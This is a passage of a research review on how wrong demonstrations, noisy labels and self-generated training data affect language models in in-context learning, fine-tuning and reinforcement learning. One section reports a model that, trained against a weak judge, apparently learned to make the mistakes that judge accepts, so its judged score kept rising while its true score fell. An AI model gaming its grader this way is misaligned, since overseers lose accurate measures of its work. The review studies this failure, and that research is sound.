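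Their programming tests show that correct demonstrations can mislead as well. Seven of the solutions they inspected went from right to wrong when the prompt had two self-written demonstrations instead of one, even though 13 of the 14 demonstrations were correct. The average length of those seven solutions fell from 23 lines to 12.5. Self-written demonstrations for these tasks averaged only about seven lines, which may have led the model to write shorter programs.

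### Real questions with doubtful answers

In Chen and colleagues' method, Self-ICL, the model first writes three new questions, then answers each one separately and uses the three question-answer pairs as demonstrations. On 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, InstructGPT averaged 53.9% with this method and 50.8% without demonstrations.

Many of the model's self-written answers were probably wrong, since it got only about half of the real questions right without help. When Chen and colleagues replaced these answers with random ones, accuracy fell but stayed above the score without demonstrations. So the answers helped, as did the questions and format.

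The method lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 35.6% on a task about when a person could have done something. Three real demonstrations with correct answers also lowered accuracy, to 39.2%, so the drop was probably not due just to faulty demonstrations.

Su, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Augmentation for Zero-shot In-context Learning*, found more cases in which Self-ICL hurt performance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it lowered the scores of three 7-billion-parameter models by 0.3 to 0.7 points compared with using no demonstrations, while human-written demonstrations raised them by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Self-ICL did help GPT-4, raising its average on BIG-Bench Hard from 64.1% to 70.8%.

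The largest drop that Su and colleagues cite comes from Chen and colleagues' results, where GPT-3.5's score on questions about cause and effect fell from 42.3% to 12.3%. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The demonstrations may have disrupted the format of its answers rather than its reasoning.

In a published failure of Self-ICL, a model is asked for the dimensions of *u*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is a vector. Without demonstrations, it picks the expected answer, 1 × 1. With Self-ICL, it writes three nearly identical questions about other vectors as demonstrations, none of which offers 1 × 1 as an option, and then gets the original question wrong. The original question is also faulty, because a note gives *u* the shape 1 × *k*, which would make *u*ᵀ*u* a *k* × *k* matrix, and that isn't among the options.

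Su and colleagues' own method avoids faulty questions of this kind by using real ones. It stores each question the model has already answered, with its answer, right or wrong. For a new question, it picks similar stored questions as demonstrations, with some preference for those the model answered confidently. With LLaMA-2-7B, the method's accuracy on MMLU was 47.3%, compared with 46.8% with human-written demonstrations and 45.4% with none.

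At that accuracy, more than half of the stored answers were wrong, although the ones picked as demonstrations may have been right more often. The method also benefits from choosing similar questions, so errors aren't the only difference being compared. Still, the result suggests that valid, relevant questions can make up for many wrong answers, at least when the answer is a single letter.

### Analogies that vary in accuracy

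Correct answers may matter more when the demonstrations are worked solutions. In analogical prompting, a model recalls and solves similar problems before the real one, all in the same reply. *SELF-DEMOS* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-3.5 scores of 77.8% on GSM8K and 37.3% on MATH for this method, against 75.8% and 33.9% for step-by-step reasoning alone.

In *Relevant or Random* (2024), Chengwei Qin and colleagues had models write unrelated examples instead, such as biology questions before a mathematics problem. On some tasks these worked as well as relevant ones or better, and Qin and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the self-written examples was the key factor. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for random labels. The findings may differ because a worked solution gives the model much more to imitate than a one-word label does.

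Asking the model to check its own demonstrations seems to help little. On tasks that involve calling software tools, He and colleagues' method scored 74.1% with two unchecked demonstrations and 74.3% when GPT-3.5 reviewed and corrected them. It scored 75.1% when GPT-3.5 picked the best two of five. The test had about 1,000 questions, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

### Instructions paired with the wrong actions

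For an agent, a demonstration pairs an instruction, such as "Retweet Gallegos's post", with the actions that carry it out. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) had a language model produce such pairs by exploring websites and tools, describing what it had done, and then trying to follow its own description. The resulting demonstrations raised the average score on ten hard web tasks from 46.8% to 61.0%.

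Murty and colleagues tested whether the pairing mattered by shuffling the demonstrations in each prompt, so that instructions came with the actions for other instructions. Accuracy was 41.4% with the shuffled pairs, 42.2% with the right pairs and apparently 40.9% with no demonstrations. (These scores seem to come from the tool tasks, where the method helped less.) So even mismatched pairs helped the agent a little, probably because they still contained valid actions. On the web tasks, the demonstrations also reduced invalid actions. When the agent had to choose a date, for example, its average number of failed actions fell from 1.3 to 0.1.

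Errors appeared to matter much more in another test. Murty and colleagues ran the demonstrations for the web tasks and removed those whose actions did not carry out the instruction. This raised the score by a further 7 points, compared with the 0.8-point difference between correct and shuffled pairs.

It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The tasks were probably different, and web tasks may depend more on getting each action right. The shuffled instructions also came from a set chosen for its similarity to the real instruction, so a wrong pair may often have been nearly right. The 7 points still matter to anyone who builds demonstrations for agents, because running a demonstration is an easy and objective way to check it.

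### Correct demonstrations that hurt

A demonstration can also do harm without containing any error. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for settings in which the researchers altered the questions in 0% to 100% of the demonstrations. Every altered demonstration still has a correct answer, so these percentages are not shares of wrong demonstrations.

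The alterations depended on the task. For sentiment, Qiu and colleagues changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say …" and switched the label from positive to negative. For logic puzzles, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the order. For word problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question is only how many there are. They left the test questions unchanged.

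| Task and number of demonstrations | Model | No demonstrations | None altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32 | Llama-2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Sentiment, 32 | Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| Sentiment, 32 | Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Sentiment, 32 | Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Sentiment, 32 | Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
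| Hard logic puzzles, 8 | Llama-3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Hard logic puzzles, 8 | Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Hard logic puzzles, 8 | Gemma 4 2B | 49.0% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Hard logic puzzles, 8 | Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Complex word problems, 16 | Llama-2 7B | Not reported | 50.5% | 28.2% |
| Complex word problems, 16 | Llama-2 13B | Not reported | 55.9% | 56.1% |
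| Complex word problems, 16 | Llama-2 70B | Not reported | 53.4% | 55.9% |

Faulty demonstrations can cause very large losses in small models but hardly affect the largest recent ones. The gains are small by comparison. Llama-2 70B gained 2.5 points on complex word problems and Gemma 4 2B gained 1.5 on hard logic puzzles, but scores varied by about as much between repeated runs. Larger models aren't always less affected. On simple word problems, Llama-2 70B lost 6.4 points while the 13B model gained 1.5.

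A control experiment helps to explain the collapse on sentiment. Qiu and colleagues replaced the sentences in the demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", presumably still labelled positive or negative. Even with all 32 replaced, 14 of the 15 models scored about 95% or more, and Llama-2 7B scored 85.6%. Meaningless demonstrations therefore did less harm than correct but one-sided ones. If "negative" repeatedly follows words of praise in the demonstrations, a small model may start labelling praise "negative" even in sentences without the "can't".

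Using only unaltered demonstrations can also lower accuracy. On test sentences altered in the same way as the demonstrations had been, Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% without demonstrations and 37.3% with 32 unaltered ones. When a quarter of the demonstrations were altered, it scored 85.2% on these sentences and still 100% on the original ones, where no model lost more than 1.5 points. The test set is small (the scores suggest about 110 sentences), but the differences are far too large to be noise. A prompt should therefore include the different kinds of question the model will face.

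### Wrong answers marked as wrong

Errors can even help if the prompt identifies them. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight mathematics questions, each with a wrong solution labelled "Incorrect" and a right one labelled "Correct". One question is how many calories are in a box of 4 bags, each holding 20 cookies of 20 calories. The wrong solution divides the calories in a bag by 4 and gets 100, while the right one gets 1,600.

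Accuracy on new questions was 1.6 points higher on average than with prompts that had only the right solutions, and it was higher in 22 of 28 combinations of model and test set. On GSM8K, the accuracy of an updated Command R+ rose from 75.6% to 86.3%. But the original Command R did worse on three of the four test sets, falling from 77.6% to 70.1% on one.

To check whether the longer prompts explained the gain, Alazraki and colleagues gave the models 14 questions with right solutions only, which made the prompts about equally long. The eight questions with paired solutions still did better in over 80% of comparisons, some of which involved tasks such as correcting a wrong solution. Adding an explanation of each mistake didn't help further, and accuracy on new questions was 1.9 points lower with explanations.

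These results don't show that unmarked errors are harmless, because the model sees the wrong solution alongside a correct one, with labels indicating which to follow. A faulty demonstration that a filter misses has no such label and no correct solution beside it.

### Errors ignored, copied or turned into a habit

The evidence is strongest for errors that have little effect on a model's answers. The experiments with random labels, invalid reasoning and shuffled instructions all changed the demonstrations deliberately and found a small average drop in performance. But the average can hide large drops on particular questions, and most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

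Researchers have also measured copying, but mainly for labels. In the copying effect, the model copies the label of a similar question, and in the sentiment experiment, small models followed a misleading pattern. For wrong steps in worked solutions, SEC's hand check shows only that faulty demonstrations and wrong answers tend to occur together. Qin and colleagues' conclusion about accuracy is consistent with this. Copying is most likely when the demonstration closely resembles the real question and the model can't easily tell that the step is wrong.

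A third possibility is that answering an unanswerable question teaches the model to invent missing information. The question about the 80 students' quiz scores gives only their average, so a demonstration that answers "12" might teach the model to make up a number whenever a question omits one needed for the answer.

This is still a conjecture. The neutral sentences had no real sentiment label, yet most models still performed well with them. SEC also gave some right answers after questions with missing or contradictory conditions. In the example about vectors, questions without a correct option seemed to cause a wrong answer, but this is one case chosen to show a failure. More importantly, the habit would show up on questions with missing information, but these experiments tested the models on ordinary questions.

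A simple, direct test would be to replace none, one or four of eight sound demonstrations with unanswerable questions that have confident answers, and count how often the model answers new unanswerable questions instead of rejecting them. Recent models that reject impossible problems without prompting might well be unaffected.

### Checking every demonstration

When a prompt has only a handful of demonstrations, it is best to check every one by hand. One faulty demonstration out of eight is 12.5% of what the model has to imitate, and a fixed prompt repeats it for every question. Even if only 8% of the source set is faulty, as in the random sample from Synthetic Prompting, about half of all prompts with eight randomly chosen demonstrations will contain at least one faulty example.

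Checking eight demonstrations would also be cheap, costing about $65 at the price of MathDebugger's thorough annotation. The checker should solve each question first, then read the reasoning line by line, since a wrong method is probably more dangerous than a slip in arithmetic. Replacing an unanswerable question is safer than assuming the model will ignore it.

The checker should also look at the whole set of demonstrations. If they are all short, or all have the same kind of answer, the model may imitate that too. Testing the model on a few hundred labelled questions, with and without the demonstrations, will show whether they help.

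Checking by hand isn't practical for methods that write new demonstrations for every question. SEC, for example, would need 6,595 demonstrations for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. Its scores on GSM8K were no better than those with human-written demonstrations, so a fixed set that someone has checked is safer for similar tasks. When each question needs its own demonstrations, they should come from a pool that people have checked or, for code and agents, from examples that have passed a test run.

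## How much faulty training examples matter

How a faulty training example changes the model depends on the kind of training. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole stored solution, while reinforcement learning uses only the stored answer.

### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Suppose the stored solution to the question about three boxes of 4 pens each, with 2 pens broken, is "3 + 4 − 2 = 5". Fine-tuning doesn't compare this solution with any other, so nothing in the process favours the right method.

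How much faulty examples matter depends on what the model has to learn from them. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 long reasoning chains. Training on chains with wrong final answers made the model only 3.2% less accurate than training on chains with right ones, whereas shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy far more. This is probably because the model mainly learns a way of working from a long chain, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. A chain that ends in a wrong answer still shows most of that, and a model of this size can already do the mathematics.

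Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training sets are harder to interpret, because filtering also changes the number and difficulty of the examples. Filtering mostly improved results in Puri and colleagues' reading tests but mostly worsened them in ALoFTRAG.

### False statements traced to the training data

Wrong facts are different because the model learns the content itself. Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,274 of the study-abroad conversations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, in which more than a quarter of the sampled answers had a clear factual error. On 50 new questions, a judge that didn't know which model wrote which answer preferred the original model 23 times and the fine-tuned one 9 times, with 18 ties. Leaving out the ties, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The original model declined to answer only twice, so it didn't win by avoiding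 questions.

The fine-tuned model's answers were nevertheless closer to Gemini's reference answers. A team that measured only similarity to its own generated data would have recorded an improvement.

Hosen then took questions on which the judge had scored the two models differently, and checked the most sensitive claims against official sources. The fine-tuned model had made four confident false statements, and the original model none on the same questions. Hosen found a related error in the training data for each:

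| False statement by the fine-tuned model | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Stanford has a "Bachelor of Medicine", with steps for admission | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford", a label made up by a template |
| Several named scholarships exist for Brazilians who study in Bangladesh | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazil, which isn't in the Commonwealth |
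| Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general test for graduate study | Requirements for a data science degree at Harvard Medical School that doesn't exist |

The Medicare case is the most convincing because both statements rest on the same false premise, that a long enough stay makes a student eligible. The Harvard case is weak because the training answer contains invented requirements for a different degree at the same school. In all four pairs, the two statements contain the same kind of error, but no sentence is copied.

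The training data could therefore explain the false statements, but Hosen didn't train a second model on corrected data to check. True but unfamiliar advice might also have led to some of them. Hosen cites Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on facts it hadn't learned in earlier training makes it more likely to invent things. Hosen proposes comparing the two models on questions whose related training answers are all correct. If the fine-tuned model does worse only on questions whose related answers are wrong, the errors in the data caused the false statements.

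### Reinforcement learning: one question, eight solutions

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning tries the pen question eight times. It gets the right answer, 10, five times. Twice it adds where it should multiply and gets 5, and once it makes an arithmetic error and gets 11.

GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, scores each solution 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. It then calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the average score of the eight solutions and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

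| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage if 10 is stored | If 5 is stored | If 37 is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the stored answer is 5, training pushes the model away from all five right solutions and towards each solution that added. The push towards each of those is more than twice as strong as the push towards a right solution would have been with the correct answer stored, because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If the stored answer is 37, no solution matches it, so all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

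In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it, like the 5, and "inactive" if it can't, like the 37. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share of each kind of wrong label. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The model averaged 24.8% before this training.

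| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active errors did more harm than inactive ones at every error rate, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. The gap was wider on three tests outside mathematics. With half the labels wrong, the model averaged 57.2% after inactive errors and 49.1% after active ones. The comparison has no run with entirely correct labels, so the harm from the first 10% of wrong labels is unknown.

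A wrong pseudo-label from a majority vote is always active at first, because the model has just given that answer more often than any other. Generated training sets labelled this way therefore contain the more harmful kind of error. Human annotators' typing mistakes will more often be inactive.

### Tolerance and damage

Three studies from 2026 show most clearly how the damage from faulty examples grows with the error rate, but their results differ on how serious the damage is.

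Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, using unit tests to grade its solutions. Each time a problem came up, there was a set probability that they would swap passes and fails for all of the model's solutions to it.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used up to 2,048 problems and replaced some of the right answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which is the worst kind of active label.

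Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used the model's own wrong answers. In a second experiment, they studied real human mistakes. They found that 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a set of questions with matching database queries, needed correction. They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and compared the results on a corrected test set.

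| Study | Model and task | Share of errors | Result against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | 5–20% | Within 1 point |
| Same | Same | 30% | 2 points lower |
| Same | Same | 40% and above | Much lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, mathematics and science | Up to 30% | Close |
| Same | Same | Up to 70% | Training still brings gains |
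| Same | Llama 3 models, mathematics and science | 50% and above | Clearly worse |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Same | Same | 100% | 9.8 points lower |
| Same | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

These results are compatible at low error rates. Plesner and colleagues had only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 5% noise, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7, so they could easily have missed a loss of 1.5 points like Zhu and Kang's. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from using different comparisons. Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of clean training, while Rahman and colleagues often ask whether the model still improves. A model can improve by 20 points and still fall 5 points short of the gain that clean labels would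 have brought.

Researchers disagree more sharply about rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points when they trained it with true answers, 24.1 with labels that were supposed to be wrong, and 21.4 with random rewards. If these results held generally, there would be little point in checking answers.

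### "Wrong" labels that were right

Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from that experiment and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the grader marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different form.

GPT-5 Pro then listed every valid answer to each problem, and a second model compared the labels with the lists. This removed 16.4% of the labels. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, compared with a 5-point gap in the earlier experiment. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer at all in a box.

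The cleaned set may still contain some correct labels. Eight in 20 implies a rate between 22% and 61%, above 16.4%, although a final hand check of 100 cases found no mistakes by the comparing model. If correct labels did remain, the true damage is larger.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Mislabelled data can't explain the gain from random rewards, because those rewards are assigned without using labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes three competing explanations and reports that the question is still open.

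One explanation is a side effect of GRPO, which limits, or "clips", how far a single update can change the model. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this limit favours behaviour already common in the model, even when the rewards are meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which happens to work well on these problems, and random rewards made it do this more often.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on new calculation problems that it couldn't have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed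 quickly when right answers lost points and wrong ones gained them.

The third explanation is that strong models gain from random rewards for reasons that have little to do with clipping or memorisation, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly addresses the concern about memorisation, because a model could also have memorised the test problems.

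Another experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), supports the view that such training brings out what a model can already do. OLMo-2, an open model, received random rewards for its replies to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards were random in both cases, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

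None of these explanations justifies tolerating wrong labels. If random rewards work by strengthening habits or memories the model already has, they won't teach it to solve problems that are beyond it, and people usually generate new training data to do that.

### The starting model

Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence that the same errors harm some models more than others. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. On graph puzzles, which are rare in training data, Qwen models also got worse once 50% of the labels were wrong.

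Llama's training scores suggest that this happened because it was memorising answers. On mathematics, they rose almost equally fast whether the labels were right or wrong. A judge also found that Llama's reasoning supported its right answers less often than Qwen's did.

Comparing two model families can't show which difference between them matters, so the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further. They used 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned the model on 43,500 problems with verified long reasoning chains. Later training then improved it markedly, even with 70% wrong labels. The gains were modest when the fine-tuning examples had only the final solutions, without the reasoning. Fine-tuning on good reasoning chains can therefore make a model more tolerant of wrong answers in later training.

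But errors can still harm a model that starts out strong. Zhu and Kang found losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had a lot of mathematical training, and the models that did worse because of errors in BIRD were much larger.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues explain with a little algebra why their model coped with so much noise. If a problem's results are reversed, every advantage changes sign. In the pen example, the right solutions would get −0.77 and the wrong ones +1.29. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

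(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

where *A* is the advantage with correct results. At 20% noise, the average push is 60% as strong as it should be but still in the right direction, and it stays so until *p* reaches 50%. The formula ignores clipping and penalties for bad formatting.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using *J*, which also measures a judge's usefulness. Here *J* is the share of right solutions that earn a reward minus the share of wrong solutions that do. The theory predicts that errors mainly slow learning when *J* is positive, but that the model learns the wrong thing when *J* is negative.

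A wrong stored answer stays the same each time the model trains on the question, so its errors never cancel out. If the stored answer to the pen question is 5, none of the five right solutions earns a reward but two of the three wrong ones do, so *J* is −0.67 for that question however good the rest of the set is. The model can still learn to multiply on that question, but only if it learns this from enough other questions.

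A judge's errors repeat in a different way, because it tends to accept the same kind of mistake each time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with the unit tests. Each judge was used in only one run, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned to make the mistakes that the weaker judge accepts.

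Random errors can also do serious harm if they are in the labels. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random whole number, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. Most such labels are inactive, so by Yang and colleagues' account they should have little effect. The model probably got worse because no correct labels were left to outweigh the lucky matches. If one of 16 solutions happens to match the random number, its advantage is +3.87, so training strongly reinforces whatever that solution did.

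### How long the training lasts

Wrong labels often do little harm at first. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy early in training rose about as fast on mislabeled questions as on correctly labeled ones, because what the model learned from the correctly labeled questions carried over to the others. With half the labels wrong, its majority answer became right on more than 60% of the questions. Progress then stalled, and accuracy on the mislabeled questions fell behind.

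In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority votes improved briefly and then deteriorated fast. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels had been falling before the collapse, so each mistake made the next more likely. When the researchers left out the wrong pseudo-labels, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes for science questions. Performance improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. A short experiment can therefore miss the harm caused by faulty training examples.

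The early period can also help to repair the labels. Yang and colleagues replaced a stored answer with the model's majority answer if that answer had stayed the same over time and its share of the votes was rising. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. A standard remedy from image classification, which keeps the examples that the model finds easiest to fit, lowered the score for active errors to 18.1%. In reinforcement learning, all solutions to these easy questions often get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

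### Learning to answer the unanswerable

Another worry about faulty questions is that training will make a model less willing to say that a question has no answer. Peng and colleagues trained three small models on puzzles and mathematics problems, with and without unsolvable ones. In some runs, they also subtracted half a point whenever a model called a solvable problem unsolvable. Each cell in the table gives the share of solvable problems the model solved, then the share of unsolvable problems it recognised.

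| Training | Llama3-8B-Distill | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% / 34.6% | 43.4% / 38.8% | 23.0% / 41.7% |
| Solvable problems only | 39.6% / 4.1% | 57.7% / 62.6% | 22.2% / 68.8% |
| Solvable only, with penalty | Not reported | 65.2% / 44.4% | 26.5% / 4.2% |
| Both kinds | Not reported | 60.6% / 84.8% | 21.6% / 85.0% |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 40.1% / 46.3% | 62.6% / 81.5% | 24.2% / 74.2% |

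Training on solvable problems more than doubled the share that the Llama model solved, but the model almost stopped recognising unsolvable ones. Both Qwen models, however, became much better at recognising unsolvable problems after the same training. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them, which is too strong given the Qwen results.

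Much of Qwen's improvement was on puzzles where a model can try all the possibilities. In one puzzle, which asks for a way to make 24 from a few given numbers, the share of impossible cases that Qwen3-4B recognised rose from 17% to 92%. On impossible questions derived from AIME, the share rose only from 14.8% to 24.0%, and adding unsolvable problems to the training brought it to about 31%. Contradictions in mathematics questions remained hard to spot regardless of the training.

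Penalising a model for calling solvable problems unsolvable can easily train it to stop refusing. If every training problem is solvable, calling one unsolvable can only lose points, so the best policy is never to do it. Qwen3-1.7B, trained this way, recognised only 4.2% of unsolvable problems. When the training data included unsolvable problems, the same penalty did little damage and slightly raised the share of solvable problems that each of the two Qwen models solved.

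An unanswerable question with a confident pseudo-label should push the model in the same direction as that penalty. Suppose that six of eight solutions correctly explain that an average score doesn't determine how many students scored 95%, and the other two give a made-up answer of 12. If the pipeline counts only numbers as answers, it will store 12 as the label. Each made-up answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each sound refusal gets −0.58. Peng and colleagues labelled all their unsolvable problems correctly, so their results don't measure this effect, but its direction is fairly clear from the arithmetic.

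Some of the unanswerable questions that a filter finds are therefore worth keeping, with "cannot be answered" as the correct answer. In Peng and colleagues' training set, 289 of the 637 problems were unsolvable. That is probably a higher share than necessary, but they didn't test smaller shares.

### How many errors a training set can tolerate

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, 10% wrong labels seem to reduce scores by 0 to 2 points when the model is already good at the task, though Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be larger if the errors are active. At 30%, measured losses range from barely visible to several points. From about 50%, losses are clear for most combinations of model and task. Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of errors, and Plesner and colleagues decline to name a threshold because their intervals include larger losses than their averages.

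A single threshold would also ignore the kind of error. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with 10% active errors scored 38.2%, about the same as one trained with 30% inactive errors. The effects of errors vary even more in fine-tuning. Training on long chains of reasoning with wrong answers did very little harm to performance in mathematics, while training on a set of advice with errors in about a quarter of its answers probably made a model less reliable.

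More data doesn't easily make up for errors. Yang and colleagues also trained on 4,000 problems with half the labels wrong, and the model scored 40.5% with inactive errors and 37.8% with active ones. With 800 problems and 10% errors, it scored 44.5% and 38.2%, though it had only 720 right labels instead of 2,000. By these figures, a filter that cut the error rate from 50% to 10% would be worth using even if it discarded four-fifths of the set.

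To measure how much the errors in a particular set harm a model, a team can correct a few hundred examples by hand, train the same model once on the originals and once on the corrected versions, and compare the two on a test set that has also been checked. Zhu and Kang did this with BIRD, and it is the most reliable method. Correcting 600 examples would cost around $5,000 at the price of MathDebugger's annotation. Both runs should last as long as the planned training, since the damage may appear only late.

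## Keeping quality up over repeated rounds

The training sets in the previous section stayed the same during training. Some newer methods instead work in rounds, with the model trained in one round writing the questions for the next. These methods need no human examples, but an error in one round can affect the questions and labels of every later round.

### How one round works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from two copies of the same base model. One copy, the questioner, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers them. Each round has four steps:

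1. The questioner writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the questioner to write questions on which about half of the answers agree.
2. The questioner writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A filter keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match its pseudo-label.
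4. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 for anything else.

The next round begins with the trained questioner and solver. If *p* is the agreement on a question, the questioner's reward is

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

minus a penalty if the same batch contains similar questions. Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.4 when eight in ten agree, and 0 when all ten agree.

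The 50% target has a theoretical basis. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.09 at 90%. Huang and colleagues cite work that links this variance to how much a model can still learn from a question. In that work, *p* is the chance of a right answer. R-Zero instead uses the share of answers that match the majority, which measures the same thing only if the majority answer is right.

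### Why split answers favour invalid questions

If the questioner asks "Tom is 12 and his father is 40. How old will Tom be in five years?", the solver will answer 17 every time and the questioner will get no reward. If the questioner replaces the second "Tom" with "he", some answers will be 17 and others 45. The questioner gets the maximum reward when the answers split evenly, although the arithmetic is as easy as before.

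Other faults can have the same effect. If a condition is missing, the solver has to make up a number, which may differ each time. If two conditions contradict each other, the answer depends on which one the solver uses. Leaving out a condition is easier than writing a hard question that still has an answer, so a reward for disagreement will tend to push the questioner towards invalid questions unless something else checks validity.

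Huang and colleagues expected the filter in step 3 to help, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. That is a good reason for the lower limit of three matching answers. But the upper limit of seven removes questions on which nearly all answers agree, and many of those are probably easy and valid.

Removing the filter lowered the average score from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general tests. This doesn't prove that the filter removed bad questions. Questions that the solver always answers the same way teach it nothing, so filtering them out could help even if the filter raised the share of invalid questions.

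### Pseudo-labels get worse each round

Huang and colleagues compared the pseudo-labels with answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, with labels from Gemini. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same trend in a similar loop, where models write and answer questions about pictures from the web. It used ChatGLM-Flash to estimate how many pseudo-labels were right.

| Pseudo-labels judged correct | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
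|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, compared with GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | Not reported |
| R-Zero, compared with Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| R-Zero with one model in both roles | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| VisPlay | 72% | 65% | 61% | Not reported |

The scores from the two R-Zero comparisons differ by 8 to 14 points, so the level depends on the judge, but both scores fall in every round. Labels were worse when the same model wrote and answered the questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause, which would fit the earlier evidence that models are poor judges of their own work.

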